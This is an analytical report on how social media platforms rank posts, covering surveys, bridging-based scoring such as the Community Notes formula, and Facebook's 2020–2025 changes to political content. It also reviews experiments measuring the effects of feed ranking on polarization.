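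Some platforms tried different wordings of a survey question until they found one whose answers matched their existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" this way. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a platform can then use an innocuous question to justify a controversial demotion. But selecting a question for its match with existing measures makes the survey much weaker as independent evidence of what users want.

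Platforms have also often been disappointed by users' answers, according to Tom Cunningham's essay *Ranking by Engagement*, because users were fairly positive about content the platforms consider sensitive, including hate speech and partisan speech. The answers depend heavily on the question. Facebook asks viewers of Reels, its short video section, "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports that a model trained on the answers identified what users wanted to see with 63.2 per cent precision, up from 48.3 per cent. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) adds that engagement, retention and satisfaction all rose.

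Reels is good evidence that a large platform can use a few answers to predict answers for a huge number of videos. But a partisan can truthfully answer that an attack on the other party matches their interests perfectly. For political posts, it would make more sense to ask whether the post helped the reader understand an issue. Even asking whether a post was "worth your time" seems to help a little. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to that question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

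### Complaints and a "respect" button

People can also volunteer an opinion by hiding a post or clicking "see less", but few do. According to a leaked Facebook analysis from 2022, people used negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. Facebook dealt with this by training a model to predict how likely a user was to dislike a post, partly from clicks on the small X in the post's corner.

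When Facebook used this prediction in ranking, ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3 per cent. Ratings for helping people understand political issues rose by 3.9 per cent, and ratings for leading to useful political discussions rose by 4.3 per cent. Viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10 per cent less common. The changes are modest, but this may be the workshop paper's most relevant result for reducing destructive conflict, because inflammatory content fell while users' ratings of political content improved.

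Complaints are easier to abuse than surveys because people choose when to make them. A 2019 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that Twitter users reported and dismissed posts to help themselves or a cause. Some platforms cap the effect of such signals or give each user a trust score. Facebook also checked whether negative reactions to an account came from a diverse group of people, and found that this identified low-quality content. With this check, an account that annoys only its political opponents should lose less reach than one that annoys everybody.

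More visible ranking controls can produce more data. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of people used theirs, but one had raised participation up to tenfold with measures such as prompts and more prominent buttons. Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to Reels in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

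Users of Threads, another Meta platform, can now write a request in ordinary language. Workshop participants had suggested something similar but doubted that people would write whole sentences. *Dear Algo* (2026) reports that people agreed with 94 per cent of the 89 matches they checked, all of which had passed the system's strictest relevance filter. Software can apparently follow such requests quite well, but as with MySky, politicians' incentives stay much the same.

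Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri also suggest new positive buttons, because "like" is an awkward response to a good argument for a position the reader opposes. Their main evidence is an experiment reported in the Center for Media Engagement's *Engagement Buttons*. In 2013, 780 Americans each read one of two news stories, about a Michigan "right-to-work" law, which lets employees keep a job without paying union dues, or about a lesbian Republican. Eight comments appeared below the story, four left-leaning and four right-leaning. The button beside each comment was labeled "Like" for a third of participants, "Recommend" for another third and "Respect" for the rest.

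The "Respect" label narrowed the gap in clicks between people who agreed and people who disagreed with comments supporting right-to-work laws, but it made no difference for comments against those laws. Comments in favour of gay rights got an average of 1.69 "Respect" clicks per person, compared with 1.02 for "Like" and 1.13 for "Recommend", whatever the reader believed. Supporters of gay rights were also somewhat more willing to "respect" opposing comments, although the difference from "Like" was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

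UT Austin's announcement, *Respect Button Is Better for Democracy Than Like Button, Study Finds* (2013), says some participants were up to 50 per cent more willing to click "Respect" on opposing comments. The journal article, *Like, Recommend, or Respect?* by Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco, more cautiously reports an effect "in some instances". The Texas Tribune adopted the button on its opinion site, as it explains in *A little respect* (2014).

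A social media platform could predict "respect" clicks for every post, just as it predicts likes. The prediction would have some of the same faults, because the most active users would click most and people in the experiment still favoured comments they agreed with. Participants also had no reason to think their clicks would affect anyone's reach. If "respect" clicks increased reach, campaigns would ask their supporters to click.

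### Scoring the post itself

A quality score is the same for every reader. To produce one, a company can pay people to rate posts, train a classifier on their ratings, or use a simple rule. Facebook's rules have drawn on how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook and how central it is in the web's network of links. A spammer can easily copy a popular post but will struggle to get respected sites to link to it. Such rules also work in languages for which a company has no classifier. But they favour established publishers, much as limits on reshare chains do.

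Facebook tested its quality terms by removing many of them for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active, with about 0.4 per cent more views of posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but it recovered and rose above that of a comparison group within three months. Quality terms can therefore increase use in the long run, though a short test may show a decrease.

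This business case may not extend to hostile posts. The largest effects in the Facebook test came from the terms for clickbait and for pages built to carry advertisements. Cunningham argues that low-quality content drives users away, while hate speech and partisan speech tend to keep them coming back. If that is right, a company that adds only the quality terms that improve retention will reduce clickbait but leave much of the hostile content in place.

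Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built classifiers aimed more directly at how people argue. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) showed 460 American news readers ten comments on a political opinion article and ten on a restaurant guide. One group saw the comments the New York Times had displayed first. The others saw those that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

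On the political article, readers thought a newcomer was less likely to face hostility in the constructive and curious versions, with the average rating falling from 4.53 to about 4.15. They also found both versions more informative and trustworthy. Personal stories made no significant difference on that article, although readers found them informative about restaurants. Readers rated the comment section, so the results can't show whether anyone came to dislike the other party less.

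Classifiers also reflect their makers' values. Jigsaw's definition of constructiveness requires specific or well-reasoned points "without disrespect or provocation". This favors people who write like newspaper columnists, and it could cause an angry account by someone the police have beaten to rank low. The team also considered compassion, nuance and respect, but chose the three qualities that its classifiers detected most accurately.

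Ranking by constructiveness also made commenters seem more favourable to Republicans, at 2.62 on a five-point scale compared with 2.24, with no significant change for Democrats. A party would notice such a difference, though it isn't necessarily bias, since the original comments may have been unusually hard on Republicans. A formula that counts comments also reflects values. The best answer to the objection is probably to publish the definitions and check how each group's posts rank under them.

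A language model can apply a written definition to any post, even one that nobody has seen yet, so it avoids the shortage of data that limits surveys. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that uses language models to let people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Users then choose the values instead of the company, though they may choose values that make their own side look good.

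A model can also predict how other people would react. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), one ranker used a language model to pick posts that it predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, but the team did not systematically validate its scores. People could test drafts of their posts on a similar model until one scored well, for example by rewording an accusation as a sincere question. The model's predictions for an average Republican may also reflect a stereotype, which is a good reason to use real Republicans' reactions where a platform has them.

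### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking uses real reactions in this way. Ovadya and Thorburn define its goal as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides, and consider "diverse approval" an especially promising signal of it. A post has diverse approval if people who normally disagree with each other respond well to it, even if they don't all agree with it. For example, a conservative may think a liberal has made a fair case for a tax and still oppose the tax.

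Ordinary averages can't detect this, but multiplying the approval rates of the two sides can:

| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided attack | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 0.045 |
| Fair argument | 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 0.225 |
| Kitten video | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.903 |

The attack and the argument have the same average, but the argument's product is five times as high. A group also can't raise a post's product just by being larger. If the left made up 80 per cent of users, 73 per cent of all users would approve of the attack and only 49 per cent of the argument, but the products would stay the same. A formula of this kind therefore promotes majority views less than a simple count of likes does, although a common objection to bridging is that it promotes them.

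The platform needs to know which side each user is on, which it can infer from their behaviour. Recommendation systems already place users with similar behaviour close together in a mathematical space. Polis, an online consultation tool used in Taiwan, sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote on each other's comments. It is harder to tell a dangerous divide from a harmless one, such as the divide Ovadya and Thorburn imagine between librarians and people who like fishing.

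To cover posts that few people have seen, a platform could predict approval among a sample of users on each side and multiply the two averages. This method uses patterns of behaviour rather than text, so it too could work in languages without a classifier. There is some evidence that the signal is useful. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that drew it from one side, and there was less engagement with bullying.

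Supporters of the one-sided attack could raise the product most by faking approval from the other side. Raising approval on their own side from 90 to 100 per cent would increase the product only from 0.045 to 0.05. Using fake accounts to raise approval on the other side from 5 to 15 per cent would triple it to 0.135. The accounts would first have to behave like genuine opponents for a while, which takes effort, but an organised campaign could manage it.

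### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, is the best-documented bridging system on a large platform. Volunteers on X write notes correcting or explaining misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating with the formula

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

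Here μ is a constant for how readily people rate notes helpful in general. The user term, iᵤ, measures how lenient a rater is, and the note term, iₙ, measures how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. The last term multiplies a number for the user's viewpoint by a number for the note's viewpoint. It raises the predicted rating when the two numbers have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The software finds the values that best reproduce past ratings, so nobody labels anyone as left or right.

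The note term alone determines a note's status. In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful at 0.40 or above and as unhelpful at −0.08 or below.

Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and raters' viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. If 90 per cent of the left and 5 per cent of the right find a note helpful, its note term is 0.275 and its viewpoint is −0.425. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.275 + 0.425 = 0.90 for the left and 0.2 + 0.275 − 0.425 = 0.05 for the right. The note term is below 0.40, so X doesn't show the note.

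A note with 50 and 45 per cent also has a note term of 0.275, so this method does not reward balance the way the product does. Its main benefit is that it corrects for having more raters on one side. If nine in ten raters were on the left, about 82 per cent of all ratings for the first note would be favourable, compared with about 50 per cent for the second, but both note terms would stay at 0.275. The threshold then excludes notes whose average support across the two sides is too low, which in this example means below 60 per cent. A note with 75 and 45 per cent would meet the threshold, but so would one with 100 and 20 per cent, even though most raters on one side did not rate it favourably.

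Another feature protects against notes that only one side has rated. When the software fits the numbers, it penalises large values, and the penalty is five times higher for the note term (0.15) than for viewpoints (0.03). Suppose many people on the left have rated a note, all favourably, and nobody on the right has rated it. The ratings are 0.8 above the constant, and the software can attribute the difference to the note or to a shared viewpoint. The total penalty is lowest when a sixth of the difference, about 0.13, is attributed to the note and the rest to viewpoint, so the note stays hidden until the right has rated it too.

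Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. In the first comparison, people who saw notes chosen by the formula were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For baseline notes, chosen by a simple 84 per cent majority of raters, the figure was 22 per cent. The team had used that survey to choose its algorithm, so the later result of 26 per cent is probably a fairer estimate. Nearly 80 per cent of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful, which is a wide gap for a bridging system. Republicans still rated these notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes.

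### Why a feed is harder than a note

Community Notes raters judge a note on its single purpose, helping readers understand a post. Posts in a feed may be jokes, news, grief or advertising, and a like can mean something different for each. Community Notes also gives each note one score for everyone, whereas people expect a feed to reflect their own interests.

Coverage is another problem. Volunteers wrote 15,368 notes in the first 45 weeks, but only 5,787 received a final score, partly because the team excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and roughly half of the remaining raters. A note can go unscored for a while, but a feed has to rank a new post within minutes. Most of the first people to see that post will be the author's followers, so early reactions will come mainly from one side. The penalties would then keep the post ranked low until others had seen it, and the low rank might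 prevent that.

The software also placed viewpoints on a single dimension because a second added little accuracy. One dimension may suit American party politics but not a country with several ethnic or religious divides. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has drawn up country-level factors for Meta to consider before it expands its community notes abroad, including safeguards for use in repressive countries.

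X began testing bridging on ordinary posts in June 2025. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that X chose posts using early likes and asked selected Community Notes contributors to rate them. Engadget's *X tests... centrism* lists the possible answers, which included "it makes a meaningful point" and "it's funny". X wanted to use the ratings to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different views like. Social Media Today noted that the ratings did not affect a post's reach at that stage, so the pilot could not show whether bridging improves a feed.

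A few smaller services have gone further. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes Sparkable, a non-profit platform that gives more visibility to posts rated highly by users who have previously disagreed. It also counts Dailymotion's video feed as bridging because the feed adds videos with different opinions on topics the user enjoys. This only exposes users to the other side, which Ovadya and Thorburn consider a doubtful signal.

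### Bland posts and shared prejudices

The kitten video in the table would beat every political post. To prevent this, a platform could keep the number of civic posts in the feed unchanged and use bridging only to choose among them. Even so, a post thanking firefighters would probably beat a careful argument about pensions, and people would learn to write what Ovadya and Thorburn call "bridging-bait". It is also unclear how many substantive posts win approval from both sides, and a platform can promote only what people have written. Over time, though, a new incentive might encourage people to write more such posts.

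A more serious objection is that the formula leaves out groups that neither side represents. Suppose that 60 per cent of the left and 60 per cent of the right approve of a post insulting a small minority. Its product is 0.36, higher than that of the fair argument in the table. If the minority counts as a third group and only 2 per cent of its members approve, the product falls to about 0.007. This fixes the example, but somebody has to decide which groups count, and each group included gets something close to a veto, which it could use against criticism of its leaders as well as against insults.

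Bridging can also penalise a true accusation. An accurate report of one party's corruption may well get 90 per cent approval from its opponents and 5 per cent from its supporters, the same ratings as the one-sided attack. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the argument that some social change depends on destructive conflict, and that some divides should not be bridged. These are good reasons to make bridging one of several terms in the ranking and to include accuracy as a separate term.

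Likes are probably the wrong form of approval for civic posts. A platform could instead ask random users on each side whether a post helped them understand the issue, predict everyone else's answers, and multiply the two sides' averages. This would give the most active users less influence and make fake accounts less useful, since their owners could not choose when to answer. But it would need many survey answers from both sides, because the predictions can be poor.

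A high bridging score does not prove that a conflict has become less destructive. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an experiment in which one intervention reduced dislike of the other party but increased support for partisan violence. A company that relied on a single measure of success, such as warmth towards opponents, could therefore promote content that makes people more willing to see those opponents hurt.

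## Facebook's changes to political and health posts since 2020

Facebook cut engagement weights on political posts before the 2023 proposal appeared, and outsiders know more about the result than about any similar change elsewhere. In the same years, the company also aimed to show people less politics. It sometimes did both at once, and it came to describe cutting the weights as a way to show less politics.

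| Date | What Facebook did | Engagement weights on political posts | Amount of political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Lower | Not a stated aim |
| February 2021 | Began tests that showed some users less politics | Tried various signals | Lower |
| August 2021 | Put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares in some tests | Lower | Lower |
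| Late 2021 to mid-2022 | Tried demoting "sensitive" topics as much as possible | Not the main change | Much lower |
| July 2022 | Applied the lower weights worldwide | Lower | Lower |
| January 2025 | Announced that it would bring political content back | Not disclosed | Higher |

### Removing downstream MSI

In an April 2019 memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The data scientist's reasons were that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them, and that political operatives and publishers said they relied more on negativity because the new algorithm favoured reshares. Facebook's data scientists later found in early tests that reducing the weight of downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content.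 Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020.

The change was limited, because a political post still earned points for the comments and shares expected from the person about to see it. It also applied only to posts that Facebook's classifiers recognised. The team behind Facebook's "Big Levers" memo later tried to cover posts that the classifiers missed. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues' directory of the leaked papers, *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, lists the launch note as "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health". The word "Replacing" suggests that another term took the place of downstream impact, in which case civic posts may have kept some of the points they would otherwise have lost.

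That April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, briefed Mark Zuckerberg on a plan to remove the boost from posts on other topics too. The plan would also extend such changes beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making them. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", Stepanov wrote to colleagues afterwards. Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

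That condition was hard to meet because MSI counts comments and reshares, so a change that stops encouraging them will nearly always lower it. A proposal could therefore fail even if it reduced misinformation and pleased users. Still, Zuckerberg's conclusion is easier to defend than his reason for it, because the model by Germano and colleagues gives grounds for leaving non-political topics alone.

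### Ranking vaccine posts by trustworthiness

In early 2021, Facebook tested a bigger change on posts about Covid-19 vaccines. It showed more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines vaccine posts selected for trustworthiness instead of popularity. According to WHYY's *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users*, these users saw nearly 12 per cent less content that fact-checkers had debunked, saw 8 per cent more content from health authorities, and had 7 per cent fewer negative interactions.

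One employee asked, "Is there any reason we wouldn't do this?" Facebook took another month to adopt many of the findings, and it shelved some of the suggestions. During that month, American states were vaccinating their most vulnerable residents. The company said it had needed time to consider and implement the changes.

The test is weaker evidence about engagement weights than it appears from the figures, because it removed popularity and added trustworthiness at the same time. Adding trustworthiness probably caused the increase in posts from health authorities. A platform would also struggle to use this method for politics. The World Health Organization is a reasonable authority on vaccine safety, but no equivalent body can settle how many immigrants a country should admit.

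The new ranking also did nothing about the comments under each post. Facebook's research that February had found that up to 60 per cent of comments on vaccine posts opposed vaccination or were reluctant about it. UNICEF and the World Health Organization were declining to use free advertising from Facebook because such comments swarmed their posts. The company's ability to detect them was "bad in English" and almost non-existent in other languages. An employee therefore suggested removing all comments from vaccine posts as a stopgap, but the company did not do so. Lowering the weight on comments has the same limitation, since it stops a quarrel from pushing a post up the feed, but people who still see the post can read the quarrel.

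Outside researchers have studied a different part of Facebook's vaccine policy, the removal of misinformation. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues found that Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, along with some pro-vaccine content, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall. They did not study the ranking change, so their finding doesn't contradict the 12 per cent. But it makes it risky to assume that a good result in a test of 6,000 people carried over to the whole platform.

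### Less weight on comments and shares

In February 2021, a month after the attack on the Capitol, Facebook began showing political posts less often to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. The company said people didn't want politics to take over their feeds, but did not say that its ranking rewarded hostility. It exempted content from official government agencies, which presumably gave those agencies an advantage over their critics.

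That August, Meta announced that it would also change the weights in some of the tests, putting less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback on it. Stepanov is one of the two people named on the announcement, which came 16 months after the briefing with Zuckerberg.

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 on internal documents about Facebook's efforts to play down politics. When the company removed predicted comments and shares from the ranking formula for political posts, visits fell by 0.18 per cent. Angry reactions to civic content fell by more than half, and bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also decreased.

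This drop in angry reactions is the most striking result in the public record, and it probably owes little to the weight on the angry reaction itself, which Facebook had cut to zero in about 2020. The total could have fallen because people saw fewer political posts, or because they saw as many as before but the posts were calmer. For example, halving the views of political posts would halve the total even if the posts were just as infuriating. Only calmer posts would mean that the feed was choosing better political content, and checking for that would require the number of angry reactions per view.

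Fewer views probably explain part of the drop. When Meta applied the lower weights worldwide in July 2022, it called them "an effective way to reduce the amount of political content" in people's feeds. Such a reduction is to be expected if political posts lose points and nothing fully restores them. Social Media Today quotes the Journal's figure that politics made up less than 3 per cent of views by then, down from 6 per cent around the 2020 election. Some of that fall would have happened anyway after the election.

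There is also some evidence that the selection improved. Meta reported in May 2022 that people in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable. But people who find most political posts worthless would say the same if Facebook showed fewer of them without choosing them any better.

Iyer writes that Facebook removed comments and shares from the optimisation for political content and eventually reduced their effect for all content. If so, Facebook partly made the broad change that Zuckerberg had resisted in 2020. Comparing political posts with other posts would then not isolate the effect of the political change, because the ranking of other posts was changing too.

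### How far to trust the company's results

Facebook changed the ranking for some users but not others in the vaccine test and the political tests, so the findings deserve more confidence than most outside research on how a ranking change affects a feed.

The public sees only some of the results of Meta's internal tests. Frances Haugen disclosed more than 1,300 documents, of which about 180 had been published by June 2023, according to the log kept by Cameron and colleagues. Congress already had Haugen's documents in 2021, so results from 2022 must have reached the Wall Street Journal another way. People tend to leak findings that alarm them, and Meta tends to announce findings that make it look good, so a test in which lower weights made no difference might never become public.

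Facebook measured posts, reactions, visits and complaints, but the results made public do not show how users felt about the other side. Someone who clicks the angry face half as often may still dislike their opponents just as much. The early, small tests also could not capture any change in what parties and publishers write.

### The attempt to mute politics

In late 2021, Zuckerberg and Meta's board decided that adjusting the formula was not enough. According to The Wall Street Journal, they were tired of claims about bias and censorship. They chose the most drastic of the options staff gave them, which was to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible.

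The heavy demotion went badly. Views of publishers that Facebook itself considered high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose. Donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022, and users disliked the change. The Washington Times (2023) reports that an internal analysis found that heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost". By the summer of 2022, Meta had settled for the lower weights. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said the company had tested various approaches and chosen ones that "reduce politics, while giving people the experiences they want".

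One possible reason trusted outlets would lose the most is that their posts are the easiest to recognise. A classifier will rarely miss a CNN report on a Senate vote, but it may well miss a meme or rumour about the same vote, which then takes the report's place in the feed. Users would see a worse mixture even if nobody posted more misinformation. This explanation is a guess, but any demotion based on topic carries the risk. Reducing the weight of engagement carries less of it, because a sober report that few people would have commented on has a smaller score to lose.

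The comparison between the two policies is probably the most useful part of the episode. On the same platform and within about a year, removing comments and shares from the formula reduced visits very little and came with less anger and bullying, while demoting the topic outright brought more complaints about misinformation. Nobody outside Meta knows whether it tested the two policies side by side on similar groups of users, so the contrast is only suggestive.

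### What happened to the reach of news

Outsiders can count reactions to Facebook posts even though they can't see the ranking weights. For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations, from January 2016 to February 2025. They added 21 non-news pages for comparison, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL.

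The average news post drew about 2,400 reactions in the year to March 2021 and about 520 in the year or so after June 2023, a fall of 78 per cent. A general loss of interest in news or in Facebook is an unlikely explanation, because news organisations kept posting at about the same rate, visits to a subset of their websites stayed fairly stable, and reactions to the non-news pages rose. The starting year includes the 2020 election, which exaggerates the fall. Compared with the two years before April 2020, when the average was about 1,550, the fall is closer to two-thirds.

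It is less clear which of Meta's changes was responsible. Talaga and colleagues matched the two significant drops to public announcements. They link the first, a drop of about a third around April 2022, to that year's wider tests and worldwide launch. But the launch came in July, and in the spring Meta was pursuing the harsher demotion, which it had not announced. If that demotion reached most American users, it could explain the drop better than the weights do, though reactions kept falling after Meta abandoned it. The second drop, in mid-2023, followed an update in which Meta said it would avoid showing several political posts in a row, which limits the amount of politics without changing the weights.

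### Italian politicians and the pages that posted more

Reactions are also an imperfect measure of visibility, because calmer posts might draw fewer reactions from the same number of readers. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, avoided this problem by using view counts for 2.5 million posts from 901 Italian accounts. Posts by members of parliament elected in both 2018 and 2022 averaged about 53,000 views before September 2021. The average fell to 26,000 from then until January 2023, and to 15,000 afterwards, a total drop of 72 per cent.

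Giglietto's figures suggest that the politicians mainly lost viewers. Reactions per post fell by 58 per cent, less than views did, and comments rose from about four per thousand views to seven. The people who still saw the posts were probably the politicians' keenest supporters and critics. So the policy made political posts much less visible, but those that people still saw were not obviously less argumentative.

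The causes of these drops are also uncertain. Giglietto links the first to Meta's expansion of its tests to more countries, but the drop began about 19 September 2021 and Meta announced the expansion in mid-October. Italy may have joined the tests before the announcement. The second drop came as interest in the September 2022 election was fading. View counts also include paid promotion, so politicians who cut their advertising spending would appear to have lost reach.

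Giglietto also followed 146 pages and public figures that the paper calls extremist, most of them hostile to vaccines, mainstream media and institutions. Their views per post fell by only 24 per cent. They posted 62 per cent more often after January 2023 than at the start, and their total weekly views rose by 14 per cent. Total weekly views for the re-elected members of parliament fell by 80 per cent, partly because they were posting less. By then the extremist pages together had more views than any other group in the study.

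In the United States, by contrast, Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality news outlets lost the most. Those outlets averaged 2,900 reactions per post over the whole period, compared with 900 for high-quality ones, but the two groups converged at a similar low level while Meta was suppressing news. This is roughly what lower weights on comments and shares should do, since outlets that depend on strong reactions have the most to lose. The Italian pages may have avoided such losses because a classifier for political content does not always detect posts about vaccines or distrust of doctors. They also responded to lower reach by posting more. Average views per post would not show that response, so a platform judging a weight reduction should also track each group's total views.

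### The return of political content

Meta kept moving away from ranking by engagement for a while. In April 2023 it said it was giving more weight to survey answers about whether posts were informative, meaningful or worth people's time. It also used a post's comments to help decide whether the post was political. In September 2024 it started adding a setting to Facebook that let people see more political content if they changed the default.

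The policy ended on 7 January 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would phase political content back into Facebook, Instagram and Threads with a "more personalized approach". Meta would treat political posts from accounts that people follow much like other posts, and would again recommend political content from other accounts. By May, Meta was describing the Facebook setting as a way to see less politics by turning off the default, so the feed no longer limited politics for users who had never changed their settings.

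Reactions to American news posts nearly doubled, from about 630 to 1,190. Talaga and colleagues date the change to between mid-November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. But the data stop in mid-February, so the start of Donald Trump's second term could account for much of the rise. In Italy, views per post for the re-elected members of parliament recovered from about March 2025, to 35,000, or 65 per cent of the original level. Views per post for the extremist pages did not recover, but by then those pages were posting more than twice as often as in 2021.

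This evidence doesn't show what the weights are in 2026. Meta has not published them, and Giglietto found no mention of the original policy in the company's transparency reports to the European Commission. If Meta literally treats political posts like other posts, predicted comments and shares would count toward their scores again, at whatever reduced level now applies to posts in general. But Meta could also have kept the lower weights for political posts and lifted only its other limits on them.

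After the reversal, the Italian politicians' posts drew 63 per cent more comments than before the policy began, despite getting about a third fewer views. Facebook giving comments more weight again could explain that pattern, but so could angrier politics. Giglietto proposes a better test, which is to predict a post's views from its reactions, comments and shares. If Facebook gave comments and shares less weight, they should have predicted views less well while the policy was in force. Running the same test on posts from 2026 would help show whether Facebook has restored the old weights, and approved researchers can already get the data from Meta.

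## Measuring the effect on hostility between groups

When Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares on political posts, angry reactions fell by more than half, but the published results don't show whether users disliked their political opponents any less. Measuring that requires surveying users as well as changing the ranking, and several research teams have now run experiments that do both. None of these experiments simply cut the engagement weights on political posts, so their value as evidence for the 2023 proposal depends partly on how closely their treatments resemble such a cut.

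### What a convincing test needs

People who choose a calmer feed may be calmer to begin with, so chance has to decide who gets the new ranking. Researchers then survey both groups before and after the change and calculate

effect = change in the treated group − change in the control group

Suppose that during an election campaign, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grows by 3 degrees under the old ranking and by 1.5 degrees under the new one. The effect of the new ranking is −1.5 degrees, even though people became more polarized under both rankings.

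An effect of that size is hard to detect because people differ so much. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the longest of these experiments, the gap had a standard deviation of 35 degrees. A common rule of thumb for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level is

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

which gives about 8,700 people per group for an effect of 1.5 degrees. Surveying the same people beforehand helps a great deal, because most of them answer similarly both times. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.9, about 1,650 people per group are enough.

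Researchers also need to register their main outcomes before they see the data. If they measure ten unrelated things that the ranking doesn't affect, they still have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" change. And the test has to last long enough for the novelty to wear off, which takes about three months in the industry's experience.

### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta on several experiments. In one of them, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. The team expected this to reduce issue polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. These users spent much less time on both platforms,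 but neither issue polarization nor affective polarization changed significantly.

Testing a chronological feed is a poor way to estimate the effect of lowering engagement weights, because a chronological feed doesn't use predictions to rank posts on any subject. Participants given a chronological feed on Facebook saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends, but also more political and untrustworthy content. The effects of these changes on hostility could have cancelled each other out. A platform that lowered the weights only on political posts would probably reduce incivility without increasing political content.

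The second experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Those users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. Again, the team detected no effect on opinions. This treatment is closer to the proposal, but it removed posts that friends had reshared instead of removing the ranking boost for posts likely to be reshared. A provocative post that came directly from a Page people followed could still rank high. The participants also knew less about the news afterward, a drawback that anyone planning to limit reshares should take seriously.

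Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that the published study of the chronological feed experiment did not account for emergency changes to the feed its control group saw. Courthouse News reports that Meta made 63 of these "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed at the start of November 2020. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent, so readers of the study might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

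Their objection is about misinformation, but it could apply to polarization too. If the emergency changes also held back inflammatory posts, the control group had an unusually calm feed for part of the experiment, and the comparison understates the effect of ordinary ranking. It is hard to tell by how much, because the public does not know the exact timing or effects of most of the 63 changes, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*. The objection weakens the null result but does not show that ordinary ranking polarizes people.

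*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run without the platform's help, that tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed, so some participants switched to the chronological feed, some switched to the algorithmic one, and the rest kept the feed they had.

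Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off did not move views back. People started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and those who already used it kept following the same accounts after it was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the Meta experiment found no political effects.

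That is a good explanation for opinions on policy but not for affective polarization, because turning on X's algorithm did not increase it either. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization changed by −0.004 standard deviations when the algorithm was turned on and by 0.002 when it was turned off. The margin of error was only 0.03 or 0.04 standard deviations, so a large effect is very unlikely, though a very small one is possible.

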